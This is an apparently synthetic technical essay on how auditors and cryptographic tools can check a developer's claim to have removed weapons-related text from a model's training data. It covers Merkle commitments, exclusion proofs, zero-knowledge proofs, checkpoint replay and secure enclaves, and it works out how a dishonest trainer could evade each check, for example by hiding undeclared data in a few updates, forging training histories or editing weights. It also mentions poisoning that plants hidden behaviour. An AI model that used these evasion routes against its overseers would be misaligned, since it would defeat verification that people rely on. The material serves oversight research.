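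Confirmation comes closest to an audit and can take three forms. In replication testing, assessors repeat the developer's tests, which for a filter would mean rerunning it. In a methodology review, they ask whether a test measures what it is meant to, such as whether a filter's recall on exam-style biology papers is evidence of its recall on web forums. In a holistic review, they examine the reasoning from the evidence to the safety conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that a methodology review cannot catch errors that appear only when a test runs. For example, an assessor could approve a filter's design without discovering that the filter had crashed halfway through the corpus.

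### Independence, publication and hazardous text

The developer usually chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues say that payment should never depend on the findings, but that an auditor may still soften a conclusion to win the next contract. Regulators in other industries have treated 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees as the point at which dependence on one client threatens its independence. Few companies build the most advanced models, so a specialist auditor could easily get more than that share from one developer. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, and at AAL-3 they would require someone other than the developer to pay for the audit.

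An independent audit is of little use to the public if the developer can suppress the result. Outside evaluators mostly work under confidential contracts negotiated case by case, and developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the evaluations. Brundage and colleagues favour giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, and a shorter or redacted version to everyone else. They also want auditors to state what the audit excluded, including anything they were refused access to, and to draw a negative conclusion when a company withholds something without a good reason.

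A short public statement about a filter could contain almost everything an outsider needs:

- the models and corpora that the audit covered;
- who drew the samples, and how large they were;
- the measured recall, with its uncertainty;
- what the developer refused to show.

Publishing a breakdown of recall by document type would be riskier, because it would show which kinds of hazardous material the model had probably learned from. The auditor could limit that breakdown to the developer and a regulator.

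The hidden test set is probably the most dangerous thing an audit creates. A few hundred documents that experts selected for their usefulness to a weapons maker are more hazardous together than scattered among billions of web pages. The auditor can reduce the risk by keeping the set inside the secure environment, limiting who reads it, and using documents that are already public. Some relevant knowledge about nuclear weapons is classified, so government specialists might have to label those documents. Secrecy also makes an audit harder to check, because other researchers cannot inspect the test set. A second auditor, bound by the same rules, would have to repeat the measurement.

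### Whether anyone has audited a filter

No auditor appears to have published the results of checking a developer's weapons filter by examining the filtered corpus. Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside assessments as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. A few collaborations with government institutes also had access to internal documentation and models' written reasoning. Most assessments focused on what models could do or tended to do, and comparatively few on companies' safeguards.

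The closest precedents for auditing a data filter are reviews of other kinds of claims. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first AAL-1 audits. They also mention an outside review of OpenAI's safety work for gpt-oss. This is closer to data filtering, but auditing the gpt-oss filter would have required access to the pretraining corpus, the removed documents and the logs.

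Auditors could practise on Apertus's public training data without waiting for a commercial developer to agree to an audit. They could measure, for example, how often experts disagree about whether a document is hazardous.

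## Committing to a dataset and proving that documents were left out

An auditor who searches a corpus has to trust that the developer did not swap it for a cleaner one, and the public has to trust the auditor. Cryptography can reduce the need for both. Before training, the developer publishes a short value that commits it to one dataset without revealing the contents. It can later prove to anyone that a particular document is or is not in that dataset. These proofs bear on the residue claim, but they do not show that the developer trained the model on the committed data, which the next section covers.

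### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always produces 32 bytes. The same file always has the same hash, but changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so publishing a hash commits the publisher to one exact file.

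A plain hash does not fully hide the file, because anyone who can guess the contents can hash the guess and compare. A commitment scheme prevents this by mixing in a random number, as *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) does in a design for valuing training data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) defines the two properties a scheme needs: hiding, meaning that the commitment leaks nothing about the contents, and binding, meaning that nobody can feasibly open one commitment to two different contents.

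A developer could commit to a whole corpus with one hash, but would then have to hand over the whole corpus to prove anything about one document. A Merkle tree avoids this. With four documents, it works as follows:

1. The developer hashes each document, which gives four "leaves", h1 to h4.
2. It joins the leaves in pairs and hashes each pair, so that a = H(h1, h2) and b = H(h3, h4).
3. It hashes those two results together and publishes only the final value, the root, which is H(a, b).

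An inclusion proof shows that a document is in the corpus. For document 3, the developer supplies h4 and a. The verifier hashes document 3, combines the result with h4 to get b, combines a with b, and checks that the answer matches the published root.

Each doubling of the corpus adds one level to the tree and one 32-byte hash to the proof. A tree over 10 billion documents needs 34 levels, because 2^33 is only about 8.6 billion, so an inclusion proof takes 34 × 32 = 1,088 bytes. Building the tree also takes little compute. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens at four bytes each is 60 terabytes, which one processor core would hash in about 17 hours at a gigabyte per second.

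### Proving that a document is absent

A filtering claim is about missing documents, so the developer needs an exclusion proof, which it can provide if it sorts the leaves by hash before building the Merkle tree. Suppose the leaves are 12, 31, 47 and 88, and the verifier asks about a document whose hash is 40. The developer reveals the leaves 31 and 47 with an inclusion proof for each. The proofs give each leaf's position, so the verifier can see that the two are neighbours. In a sorted tree, 40 could only lie between them, so the document is not in the tree. For 10 billion documents, the two proofs total about 2.2 kilobytes.

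The proof fails if the tree is not sorted. A developer who arranged the leaves as 12, 31, 47 and 40 could reveal 31 and 47 as neighbours and hide 40 at the end. Checking a few random pairs would almost certainly miss one misplaced leaf among 10 billion, so the verifier has to check all 320 gigabytes of leaves or get a separate proof that they are in order. A sparse Merkle tree avoids this problem by giving every possible hash its own fixed place in a tree 256 levels deep. A document is absent if its place is empty. Almost all the branches are empty and anyone can compute their hashes in advance, so the proof is still only about a kilobyte.

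The developer could also publish every leaf. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, a system in which the trainer posts a sorted list of commitments to all its training examples. If these are plain hashes, anyone can check the order and look up a document without asking the developer. But copyright holders could then look up their own works, which developers want to avoid. Even a single exclusion proof reveals a little about the dataset, because anyone who holds one of the two neighbouring documents can recognise its hash.

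An exclusion proof does not show whether the developer filtered out a missing document or never collected it. To provide direct evidence of removal, the developer can commit to the corpus both before and after filtering, then prove that a document such as a weapons manual is in the unfiltered tree and absent from the filtered one.

### Matching text that has changed slightly

A file's hash depends on its exact bytes. If the corpus contains a nerve-agent manual with one more space than the verifier's copy, the developer can truthfully prove that the verifier's copy is absent. Because web copies are rarely identical, a developer that never ran a filter could pass most queries by accident. A developer that wanted to cheat could add a space to every document. There are three main remedies, and each introduces its own errors.

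The simplest method is to normalise the text before hashing it, for example by converting it to lower case and deleting spaces and punctuation. This causes almost no false alarms, but one changed word or an added page header still prevents a match.

Another remedy is to hash overlapping passages instead of whole documents. Liu and Sharma (2026) do this in *Training Witnesses*, a system for certifying training runs. They hash every run of L consecutive tokens, with L set to 32 in their example code, by treating the tokens as the digits of a large number:

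t1 × a^(L−1) + t2 × a^(L−2) + … + tL, reduced modulo a large prime p.

To move along by one token, the program subtracts the first term, multiplies by a and adds the new token, so long runs take no more computation to hash than short ones. Someone could construct two runs with the same hash value, so Liu and Sharma add a cryptographic hash of each batch of data.

Passage hashes can find a paragraph of a manual pasted into a long web page, but each changed token breaks up to 32 of the hashed 32-token runs. A 400-token passage has 369 runs. If someone changes a random 5% of its tokens, each run survives with probability 0.95^32, or about 19%, so roughly 70 runs still match. If they change 20%, the expected number of surviving runs is 0.3, so the check would usually miss the passage.

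Hashing every run in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens produces about 15 trillion leaves, or 480 terabytes. The developer can keep only the runs whose hash is divisible by 64, which cuts the total to 7.5 terabytes. The verifier would select the same runs, because the choice depends only on the text. The chance that the rule discards all 369 runs of the passage is about 0.3%.

Similarity hashes tolerate more scattered changes. With MinHash, described in the previous section, each document has 20 groups of five numbers, and two documents count as possible copies if any group matches. The developer can build one sorted tree for each group and prove that none of a manual's 20 groups appears in the corresponding tree. The proof takes about 45 kilobytes. The error rates are the same as in an auditor's search. Very close copies are almost never missed, but about half of those with a similarity of 0.5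 are.

False matches can prevent a developer from proving that the manual is absent. If a corpus contains 100,000 papers that each have a similarity of 0.1 to the manual, about 20 of them will match it in at least one group. Even if all 20 are harmless, the developer has to show them to someone.

| Method | What defeats it | False alarms | Leaves for 10 billion documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | Any changed byte | Practically none | 320 GB |
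| Normalised text | One changed word, an added header | Very few | 320 GB |
| 32-token runs | A change every few words | Shared quotations and legal notices | 480 TB, or 7.5 TB if 1 in 64 is kept |
| MinHash, 20 groups | Heavy rewriting, or a short passage in a long page | Harmless documents with similar wording | 6.4 TB |

A translation or a thorough paraphrase defeats all four.

The verifier also has to know that the developer calculated the hashes from the real training text. It can ask the developer to open random leaves, then recalculate their hashes itself. But a developer could falsify only the entries for its few thousand hazardous documents, and a random sample from 10 billion leaves would almost always miss them. Detecting this requires an auditor who recalculates every hash or a zero-knowledge proof, described below.

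### Asking about a secret list

A list of the most useful weapons documents is dangerous to publish, so the verifier needs to query the corpus without revealing the list. Sending the developer only hashes of the listed documents would still reveal part of it. The developer can't reverse a hash, but it can hash every document it holds, including those it removed, and look for matches. It would learn which of its own documents are on the list and could remove just those.

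A technique called blinding hides the queries from the developer as well:

1. The developer chooses a secret key k and publishes a sorted list of H(x)^k for every document x. The power here is an operation that is easy to perform with k and infeasible to reverse without it.
2. For each document d on its list, the verifier chooses a random number r and sends H(d)^r, which looks random to the developer.
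3. The developer applies its key and returns H(d)^(rk).
4. The verifier removes r, which leaves H(d)^k, and looks for this value in the published list.

The verifier learns which of its documents are in the corpus, and the developer learns only how many it asked about. Outsiders can't test documents against the published list without the key k, so the developer can decide who may ask and how often. The verifier should download the whole list, because requesting a single entry would show the developer whether that document is in the corpus. The developer must also prove that it used the same key each time and that the list came from the committed corpus.

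Alternatively, both sides can inspect a program that makes the comparison, then run it where neither can see the other's data. Lawfare describes how OpenMined, the non-profit that develops PySyft, demonstrated this kind of mutual inspection with two partners.

### Why the date of the commitment matters

A developer that sees the verifier's list before it commits can delete just those documents. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* describes a certification procedure with this order of events, in which the provider sees the audit data before committing to its model. A developer that commits after training can also commit to a cleaned copy of the corpus. A safer order is:

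1. The verifier commits to its secret list, so that it can't later add a document it happens to know is in the corpus.
2. The developer commits to the corpus and the filter.
3. The developer trains the model.
4. The verifier sends its queries, and the developer answers them.

Several designs require a commitment to the data before training. In *OVIG* (2026), a system for checking outsourced training, the model owner places the Merkle roots of the dataset and the initial model on a blockchain, a public ledger that is very hard to alter. The roots cover a "canonical serialization", an agreed way of writing the data as bytes, so that honest parties calculate the same roots from the same documents. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose that the trainer publish one hash covering the dataset, the initial weights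 and the training specification.

A commitment published with the finished model is weaker. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed statements that tie dataset hashes to the exact model file that users download. The signature lets users confirm who made the statement and which file it covers, but the signer could have prepared the hashes at any time before release.

A single commitment before pretraining is also not enough, because developers keep adding data, sometimes until shortly before release. They would need to publish a separate root for each later corpus before the training stage that uses it.

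A timely commitment does not show that the committed dataset is genuine. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) proposes a way to certify models trained on secret data, but does not cover attacks in which the provider freely chooses or forges the dataset. The method relies on outside authentication, trusted data sources or further proofs to rule those attacks out.

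### Proving that every document passed the filter

Exclusion proofs cover only documents that the verifier already has. A stronger proof would show that every document in the committed corpus scored below the filter's threshold. The developer could in principle do this with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a computation gave a stated result without revealing its private inputs. The verifier would see only the Merkle root, a commitment to the classifier, the threshold and the proof.

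*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how such proofs work for neural networks. The prover rewrites the network as equations over whole numbers modulo a large prime and commits to the intermediate values. Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication, in which each result is a long sum. The sumcheck protocol checks these sums in rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the prover must answer consistently, which halves the number of terms left to check. A sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds, and a false total almost certainly fails. For functions that are awkward to express as sums, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table of correct pairs.

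The copyright audit by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues has a similar structure. For a training set of about 1,000 flower images, they proved that the features a model extracted from each image were dissimilar to those of a copyright holder's image. The audit cost $108, or about 10 cents per image. At that price, checking 10 billion documents would cost $1 billion, although the comparison is crude because text and images differ.

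Proving a filter should be easier than proving a training run, because a filter needs only inference, which means running a finished model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes training as substantially harder to prove than inference. The obstacle is the amount of text. The published systems that Xia and colleagues compare take about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token, so 15 trillion tokens would take one machine roughly 9,500 to 430,000 years. Even the lower figure, which rests on a vendor's blog post, comes to about $170 million if a graphics processor (GPU) costs $2 an hour. Checking each proof takes the verifier only milliseconds to seconds.

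Developers could reduce the computation by using a classifier built for filtering, which can be much smaller than the language models in these tests. A keyword blocklist, like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, would leave only about 8% of documents for the classifier, although the developer would also have to prove that the rest contained too few listed terms to need classifying. Handling the text inside a proof also takes computation. Xia and colleagues cite 463 seconds on a server for committing to 268 million values and proving the commitment. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens at one value each would take about 300 server-days, which a large developer could manage.

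Another method uses less computation by counting labels instead of running the classifier. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) includes each example's source, licence and processing history in its leaf, and proves in zero knowledge that the number of examples used from each category stayed within a quota. A developer could add a "flagged" category with a quota of zero, but the verifier would then have to trust the labels.

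### Proving a random sample

A proof for a random sample of documents is already feasible. After the developer commits to the dataset, the verifier chooses documents at random, and the developer proves that each one scores below the threshold. The filter in the earlier example discards 1% of the corpus, so if it had never run, about 1% of the committed documents would score above the threshold. A sample of 300 would then have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

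*zkLLMPoT* (2026) gives a way to prove how well a committed model performs on text that an auditor chooses after the commitment. Proving the main operations for one 512-token passage takes 41 to 59 seconds on a single GPU for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. At three passages per document, 300 documents would take only 10 to 15 hours. Such a proof does the same job as an auditor rerunning the filter on a sample, but nobody outside the company sees the documents.

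Proving a larger sample of a million documents would take four to six years on one GPU. Even then, up to about 30,000 failures could go unnoticed, as with an auditor's random sample of the same size.

Most current provers also replace the decimal-like arithmetic that GPUs use with whole-number arithmetic, which changes the network's scores slightly. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues reported a drop in accuracy of 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points on three image datasets. A document close to the threshold could therefore pass the original filter and fail the proof. The developer can avoid this by filtering the corpus with the whole-number version from the start.

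### What a valid proof leaves open

The proof does not show that the classifier is effective. The proof would also verify for a classifier that scored every document zero, or for the two-stage Anthropic filter described earlier, which had no useful effect on the model. Xia and colleagues warn of a similar trick with language models, in which a provider chooses a large model's weights so that it does no more than a small one, and the proof still verifies.

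The verifier can measure the classifier's recall if the developer commits to the classifier first. The verifier then sends 300 hazardous documents that the developer has not seen, and the developer proves the score of each one. The proofs would take about as long as those for the random sample. The verifier could use the documents only once, because the developer would then have seen them.

The proof software can also contain errors. Xia and colleagues tested a reworked public version of zkLLM, a system for proving the outputs of language models. The software rejected shortened inputs and corrupted intermediate values, but it still accepted the proof when they changed the model's weights, because the code did not tie the weights to the claim. A developer using that code for a filter could commit to a strict classifier and run a lax one. A verifier should therefore try to get false claims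 past the software before relying on it.

### Who has published commitments

Several research projects have studied commitments to training data, but they are far from handling a commercial pretraining corpus. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested ZkAudit on image classifiers and a film recommender in April 2024. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* followed in October 2025 and *OVIG* in June 2026. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say a system for verifying training should support claims about filtering data by content. They estimated in June 2026 that a proof of concept was about three years away.

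Liu and Sharma's project is the closest to public use. In September 2026 they released a leaderboard to which developers can submit records of their training runs. The site checks each record and compares its data hashes with a collection of known corpora. It stores the hashes in a Bloom filter, a compact table in which a lookup always finds a stored item but sometimes gives a false match for an absent one. With a 1% false-match rate, a filter for 10 billion documents would take about 12 gigabytes.

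Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Their paper is unclear about how much it would help with a closed corpus. They say the system can certify that a test set was absent from the training data when only the weights are public. But they require the training data to be public too for protection against a trainer who falsely claims to have withheld a document, which is what a developer making a false filtering claim does.

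A developer could publish a root without adopting any of these systems. The root would be 32 bytes long and reveal practically nothing about a large corpus. The EU's Model Documentation Form already has a place for a hash of the model's weights, and a provider could add the dataset's root beside it. For an open model such as Apertus, outsiders could calculate a root from the public data, but a root calculated now would not show what the files contained when training began.

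## Proving that the committed data produced the model

A developer can publish the Merkle root of a clean corpus, answer every exclusion query truthfully, and still train the model on other files. The root fixes the contents of a dataset but does not show that any model was trained on it. To support that claim, the developer needs a proof of training data, a protocol that lets a trainer convince a verifier that stated data produced a given model.

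According to *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023), a verification protocol should nearly always pass an honest trainer and nearly always fail one that reports the wrong dataset. A dishonest trainer has an advantage because it already has the finished weights and can take its time inventing a training history that ends in them. The simplest false history is one that claims training started from those weights.

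The verifier could repeat the whole training run, but a government that did this for every developer would have to spend as much on computing as all of them combined. The resulting weights would not exactly match the developer's either. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In the 32-bit format common in training, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the chip works from left to right and 1 if it subtracts 100,000,000 from itself before adding 1. Different chips add numbers in different orders, and the differences build up over many steps.

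### Replaying saved checkpoints

Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021, has the verifier repeat only small parts of the run. They wanted to settle disputes over who owns a model, since a thief would struggle to document how it was trained. The protocol works as follows:

1. During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals (checkpoints) and records the data order, settings and random seeds.
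2. The verifier picks some intervals, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, and trains on the recorded data.
3. The verifier compares its result with the developer's next checkpoint and accepts the interval if the two are close enough.

If W₀ is the checkpoint at the start, W₁ the one the developer reported at the end, and Ŵ₁ the verifier's own result, the error is

‖Ŵ₁ − W₁‖ / ½(‖Ŵ₁ − W₀‖ + ‖W₁ − W₀‖).

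The error is the distance between the two results divided by how far the weights moved. If both runs moved the weights by 10 units and ended 0.2 units apart, the error is 0.02.

The main burden on the developer is storing checkpoints. For a model with a trillion parameters, one checkpoint takes about 12 terabytes if it holds the weights and the two running averages that a typical training algorithm keeps for each weight. Developers save checkpoints during large training runs anyway, though perhaps less often than the verifier would like. The verifier needs hardware similar to the developer's, and replaying 1% of the intervals between checkpoints takes about 1% of the original computation.

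Replay catches a developer who trained on different data in one of the chosen intervals. But proof-of-learning only aims to stop cheats who use less computation than the original run, and a developer hiding part of its data can use more. Other researchers soon found ways to forge a training history that passes replay. A forger can choose "random" starting weights close to the finished ones. It can also craft or reorder batches of text so that each update moves the weights in a direction chosen in advance.

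A developer can also hide small changes within the tolerance. *OVIG* reports training models with slightly altered gradients (the quantities that determine each update), which changed selected answers but left benchmark scores almost unchanged. This attack got past proof-of-learning even when the developer saved a checkpoint after every step.

OVIG compares gradients instead of weights. It first runs the same training on different GPUs to measure how much honest results differ, then rejects anything outside that range. No attack succeeded in tests on language, image and diffusion models. The system added 14.3% to the computation, and saving evidence only every 2,000 steps cut storage almost 2,000-fold. But OVIG is designed for a customer who publishes a dataset and pays someone else to train on it. A developer making a filtering claim plays both roles, so nobody independent sets the task.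 The verifying committee also sees the data in a dispute.

### A random seed that depends on the data

Choi and colleagues prevent forged training histories by not letting the developer choose the starting weights or the order of the data. The developer hashes every document, combines the hashes with a short random number, and hashes the result to get a seed. A public algorithm turns the seed into the starting weights and the data order. Changing one character in one document gives a completely different order, so a forger cannot design a batch for a particular moment in training. The verifier can recompute the seed from the document hashes, without the documents. Choi and colleagues suggest building the seed from a Merkle tree, so the dataset's published root could also be used to compute it.

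They then test whether the saved checkpoints match this order by measuring how strongly the model has memorised each document at each checkpoint. The memorisation score is the model's average loss on held-out text minus its loss on the document. If the held-out loss is 3.0 and the document's loss is 2.9, the score is 0.1. The score peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the document, then fades. The verifier can check whether scores for a 1% sample of the data peak at the expected checkpoints, without any retraining.

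The verifier needs about 1.3% of the original training compute to run these tests, plus the compute to replay any suspicious segments. The developer has to fix the seed and data order and save checkpoints. Choi and colleagues ran simulated attacks on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 trained on 8.8 billion tokens in 18 segments. They also found the memorisation pattern in the open Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. The pattern was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training.

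| False report | What reveals it |
|---|---|
| Gluing: the developer joins the start of one run to the end of another, hiding the second run's earlier data | A sudden jump in the weights, and no memory of the data before the join |
| Interpolation: the developer invents checkpoints to smooth out that jump | No memorisation peaks at the invented checkpoints |
| Subtraction: the developer claims data that it skipped | Too many of the claimed documents show no peak |
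| Addition: the developer trains on undeclared data as well | An unusually large change in the weights, which replaying the segment confirms |

Undeclared additions matter most for a filtering claim, and they are the hardest to catch. The memorisation test does not help, because the verifier can't test documents it doesn't know about. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues added undeclared computer code amounting to 5% of a single segment, roughly 25 million tokens. Retraining the segment exposed the addition. But they acknowledge that a developer could escape detection by adding a modest amount of data to a few segments. The developer could also skip some declared text to make room for the undeclared text, which would hide the jump in the weights.

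A verifier with its own list of hazardous documents could run the memorisation test on them. Each checkpoint would serve as the reference model for the next, a much better reference than outsiders have for membership inference. The test would still miss undeclared documents that are not on the list.

Choi and colleagues describe their tests as heuristics without a proof of security. In the OVIG experiments, their protocol failed to detect the altered-gradient attack in at least one setting. The verifier also has to see the data, weights and code, so the protocol suits a trusted auditor better than the public.

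### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

In principle, a zero-knowledge proof removes both problems. The developer proves that every update followed from the committed data and the previous weights, without revealing either to the verifier. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, such a proof would fail if a trainer swapped in a document from outside the approved set, skipped or reordered updates, or changed the settings. Because the proof covers every update, even one false update makes it fail.

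The obstacle is how much computation the proofs take. *zkDL* (2023) introduced what its researchers call the first zero-knowledge proof for deep learning training. Later systems include Kaizen, tested on the image classifier VGG-11, and VeriLoRA, for language models. VeriLoRA and Verifiable Fine-Tuning use low-rank fine-tuning, in which only a small add-on to the model changes. Xia and colleagues collected the proving times for those two, *zkLLMPoT* reports Kaizen's, and Liu and Sharma report zkDL's. These times are not directly comparable because the researchers used different hardware and security settings.

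| System | Scale | Time to prove one update |
|---|---|---|
| zkDL | 10 million parameters | Under a second |
| Kaizen | VGG-11 | About 15 minutes |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Model size not reported, 2,048-token inputs | 17 to 31 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds |

A verifier can check a Verifiable Fine-Tuning proof in under 0.2 seconds, but producing a proof takes the developer far more computation. With VeriLoRA, proving an update takes about 1,000 times as much computation as the update itself. At that ratio, proving a 90-day training run on the same machines would take almost 250 years. Pretraining could be worse, because every weight changes at every step and the developer can't reuse a commitment to a frozen model. Memory is also a limit, since proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in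 total. The proof fits on a single GPU only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

Some systems reduce the work by proving only a random sample of training steps, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025). A single false step can then go undetected. The same paper notes that these proofs do not hide the training procedure, because the verifier needs to know which computation it is checking. A developer that treats its procedure as a trade secret may object to this even if its data stays private.

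A "proof of training" may not prove which data produced the model. The system in *zkLLMPoT*, for example, proves only how well a committed model performs on chosen text. It is fast because it leaves out the training steps, and the computation it needs does not depend on how long the training run was. An auditor could still use it to test the effect claim on a secret model, such as by checking that the model's loss on specialist weapons text is high.

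### Training Witnesses

In September 2026, Liu and Sharma proposed a cheaper method that has the developer's own machines do the replaying. A program called the prover runs beside the training code and writes a certificate, which they call a witness. Anyone can then check the certificate without repeating the training. For each update, the prover does the following:

1. It records a compact summary (sketch) of the weights, a hash of the optimiser's running averages, and hashes of the batch of data.
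2. After the update, it records the new weights and running averages in the same way.
3. It calculates a pseudo-random number from everything recorded so far, which determines whether it will check this update. The trainer can't predict the number, because it depends on results the trainer has already committed to.
4. If the update is chosen, the prover runs it again from the same inputs. It compares the sketch and all the running averages, plus one weight picked at random.
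5. When the developer saves a checkpoint for release, the prover records a hash of all the weights and a few sampled values.

The sketch has to be quick enough to compute at every update. It also has to tolerate small rounding differences, because the verifier will later recompute it from the released weights on another machine. These differences would completely change an ordinary hash. The prover instead multiplies each weight matrix θ by a fixed random matrix Q, which has far fewer columns than rows, and records a hash of the result, θQ. If someone changes one row of weights by δ, the sketch stays the same only if δQ = 0. Any set of rows of Q no larger than its number of columns is linearly independent, so a change that leaves the sketch the same must alter more weights than Q has columns. For a row of 1,000 weights and a Q with 10 columns, that is at least 11 weights. The proof assumes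 exact arithmetic, and Liu and Sharma tested separately how the sketch behaves with rounding.

The optimiser's running averages don't need this tolerance, so the prover uses a stricter hash. Each round misses a difference at most half the time, so 20 rounds would all miss it at most about once in a million times.

For the data, the prover records a cryptographic hash of the whole batch, which ties the batch to the certificate. It also records the rolling hashes of short token runs described in the previous section, which let a verifier look up a passage.

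The records form a chain. Each contains a hash of the previous record and a signature from a key the prover uses only once, so altering an old record breaks the chain. Liu and Sharma also have the prover extract the compiled update program, measure its size and record its hash, because a trainer could otherwise store undeclared text in the training program instead of the batches.

The verifier checks that a genuine copy of the prover signed the certificate, that the released weights match a recorded checkpoint, that the update program never changed, and that the updates chosen for replay passed. It also checks that each record starts where the last one ended, so a developer cannot insert an undeclared update between two records. To train on undeclared data, the developer would have to record one batch and train on another, and only replay catches that. The verifier needs one processor core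 and a constant amount of memory, though its running time grows with the length of the training run.

### Tests and assumptions

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, replaying 1% of updates. On two GPUs, training the 2-billion-parameter model took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more GPU memory. This setup suits the system best, because it can copy data while the GPUs wait for each other.

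They also tried swapping, adding and removing training text. The system detected these changes almost every time once they were large enough to poison a model by planting a hidden behaviour in it. But they spread the changes evenly over the run, which makes them easier to catch than changes packed into a few updates. In a separate test, they optimised a 100-million-parameter model to change its answers without changing its sketch. The sketch still detected every altered model they plotted.

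The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The trainer cannot forge signatures or find two inputs with the same hash.
- The trainer cannot forge or modify the part of the prover that signs the records, even though it runs on the trainer's own machine. In the fast version, this depends on obfuscated code. Liu and Sharma gave an AI agent eight hours to produce a false certificate, and it failed, but they did not commission a full security audit.
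- The trainer gets one attempt per certificate, and an abandoned run counts as a failure.
- The verifier has the starting weights, and nobody has hidden earlier training in them.

The third assumption may be hard to meet in a large pretraining run, which typically stops and restarts several times because of hardware faults. If the verifier allows restarts, a dishonest trainer could blame a fault whenever the prover chose a false update, then go back and try again.

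What a verifier can ask depends on how much the developer discloses.

| Setting | What the verifier has | Queries that Liu and Sharma support |
|---|---|---|
| Open training | The weights, training data and training procedure | Whether a document was used, and whether it was left out |
| Open weights | The weights but not the training data | Whether a document was used |
| API only | The model's answers | Neither |

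As the previous section noted, a filtering claim needs the first setting, so developers who keep their corpora secret cannot use the system. It is better suited to open projects such as Apertus, although the Apertus models are larger than any Liu and Sharma tested.

### How much replay is enough

If the prover replays each update with probability p, the chance of missing all k false updates is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At a 1% replay rate, that chance is 1% with one false update, 63% with 100, and 99% with 500.

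The table applies the formula to a model trained once on the 15-trillion-token corpus from the earlier examples, which takes 1.5 million updates at 10 million tokens per update. The table assumes that the developer packs the undeclared text into as few updates as possible.

| Undeclared text | False updates | Chance of detection, 1% replay | Chance of detection, 10% replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens | 1 | 1% | 10% |
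| 150 million tokens | 15 | 14% | 79% |
| 300 million tokens | 30 | 26% | 96% |
| 1 billion tokens | 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5 billion tokens | 500 | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Hazardous text is a tiny share of a corpus, so it falls in the upper rows. The example corpus has 100,000 hazardous documents averaging 1,500 tokens each, which is 150 million tokens, or one part in 100,000. A developer that committed to a clean corpus but secretly trained on all of these documents in 15 updates would go undetected by a 1% replay 86% of the time. Secretly training on the 300 million tokens of biology text used in the *Deep Ignorance* fine-tuning attacks would go undetected 74% of the time.

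Mixing the same 100,000 documents evenly through the run would put them in almost 100,000 different updates, and a 1% replay would be practically certain to catch one. So a cheating developer would concentrate them in a few updates, preferably near the end of the run, where the model has less time to forget them.

A verifier who wanted a 95% chance of catching 15 false updates would need about 18% of all updates replayed. Varying the rate would take less compute. Late pretraining and fine-tuning are short compared with the main run, so the prover could replay every update in those stages and 1% of the rest.

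The formula assumes that replaying a false update always exposes it. This is reasonable for a developer who trains on different text, because that changes the optimiser's running averages, which the prover compares in full. Liu and Sharma's proof gives a weaker guarantee against a developer who edits the weights directly, leaves the running averages alone, and shapes the edit so that the sketch doesn't change. Only the check of one randomly chosen weight could then reveal the edit. If the edit touched 1 million weights out of 2 billion, a replay would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of finding it, and at a 1% replay rate the chance of detection would be 1 in 200,000 per update. The optimisation test suggests that such edits are hard to make useful, but it covered only a small model.

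Replay also can't detect honest filtering mistakes. If the filter missed 5,000 hazardous documents, they are part of the committed corpus, and every replay of training on them will pass.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Training Witnesses depends on a program running on a computer that the developer controls, which is its weak point. Secure enclaves, also called trusted execution environments, can measure the code they run and sign a statement about it with a key built into the chip. Some GPUs, including Nvidia's H100, offer the same protection. The verifier checks the signature and has to trust the chip and its manufacturer instead of the developer's computer, but doesn't have to repeat any computation.

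Guo and colleagues explain why ordinary attestation is not enough to support a claim about data. The chip usually measures the code when the program starts, before the training data arrives, so the signed statement identifies the program that ran but not the data it trained on. Attackers have also repeatedly extracted secrets from the chip's protected areas. Anyone who obtains a leaked signing key can produce valid-looking statements about training that never happened.

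In ExclaveFL, the hardware signs a record for every processing step. Each record ties together hashes of the input data, the code and the output. An auditor can link the records into a graph that leads from the raw data to the finished model. The design does not rely on keeping anything secret from the computer's owner, since the signing keys stay in hardware that software cannot read. ExclaveFL reduced training speed by less than 12%.

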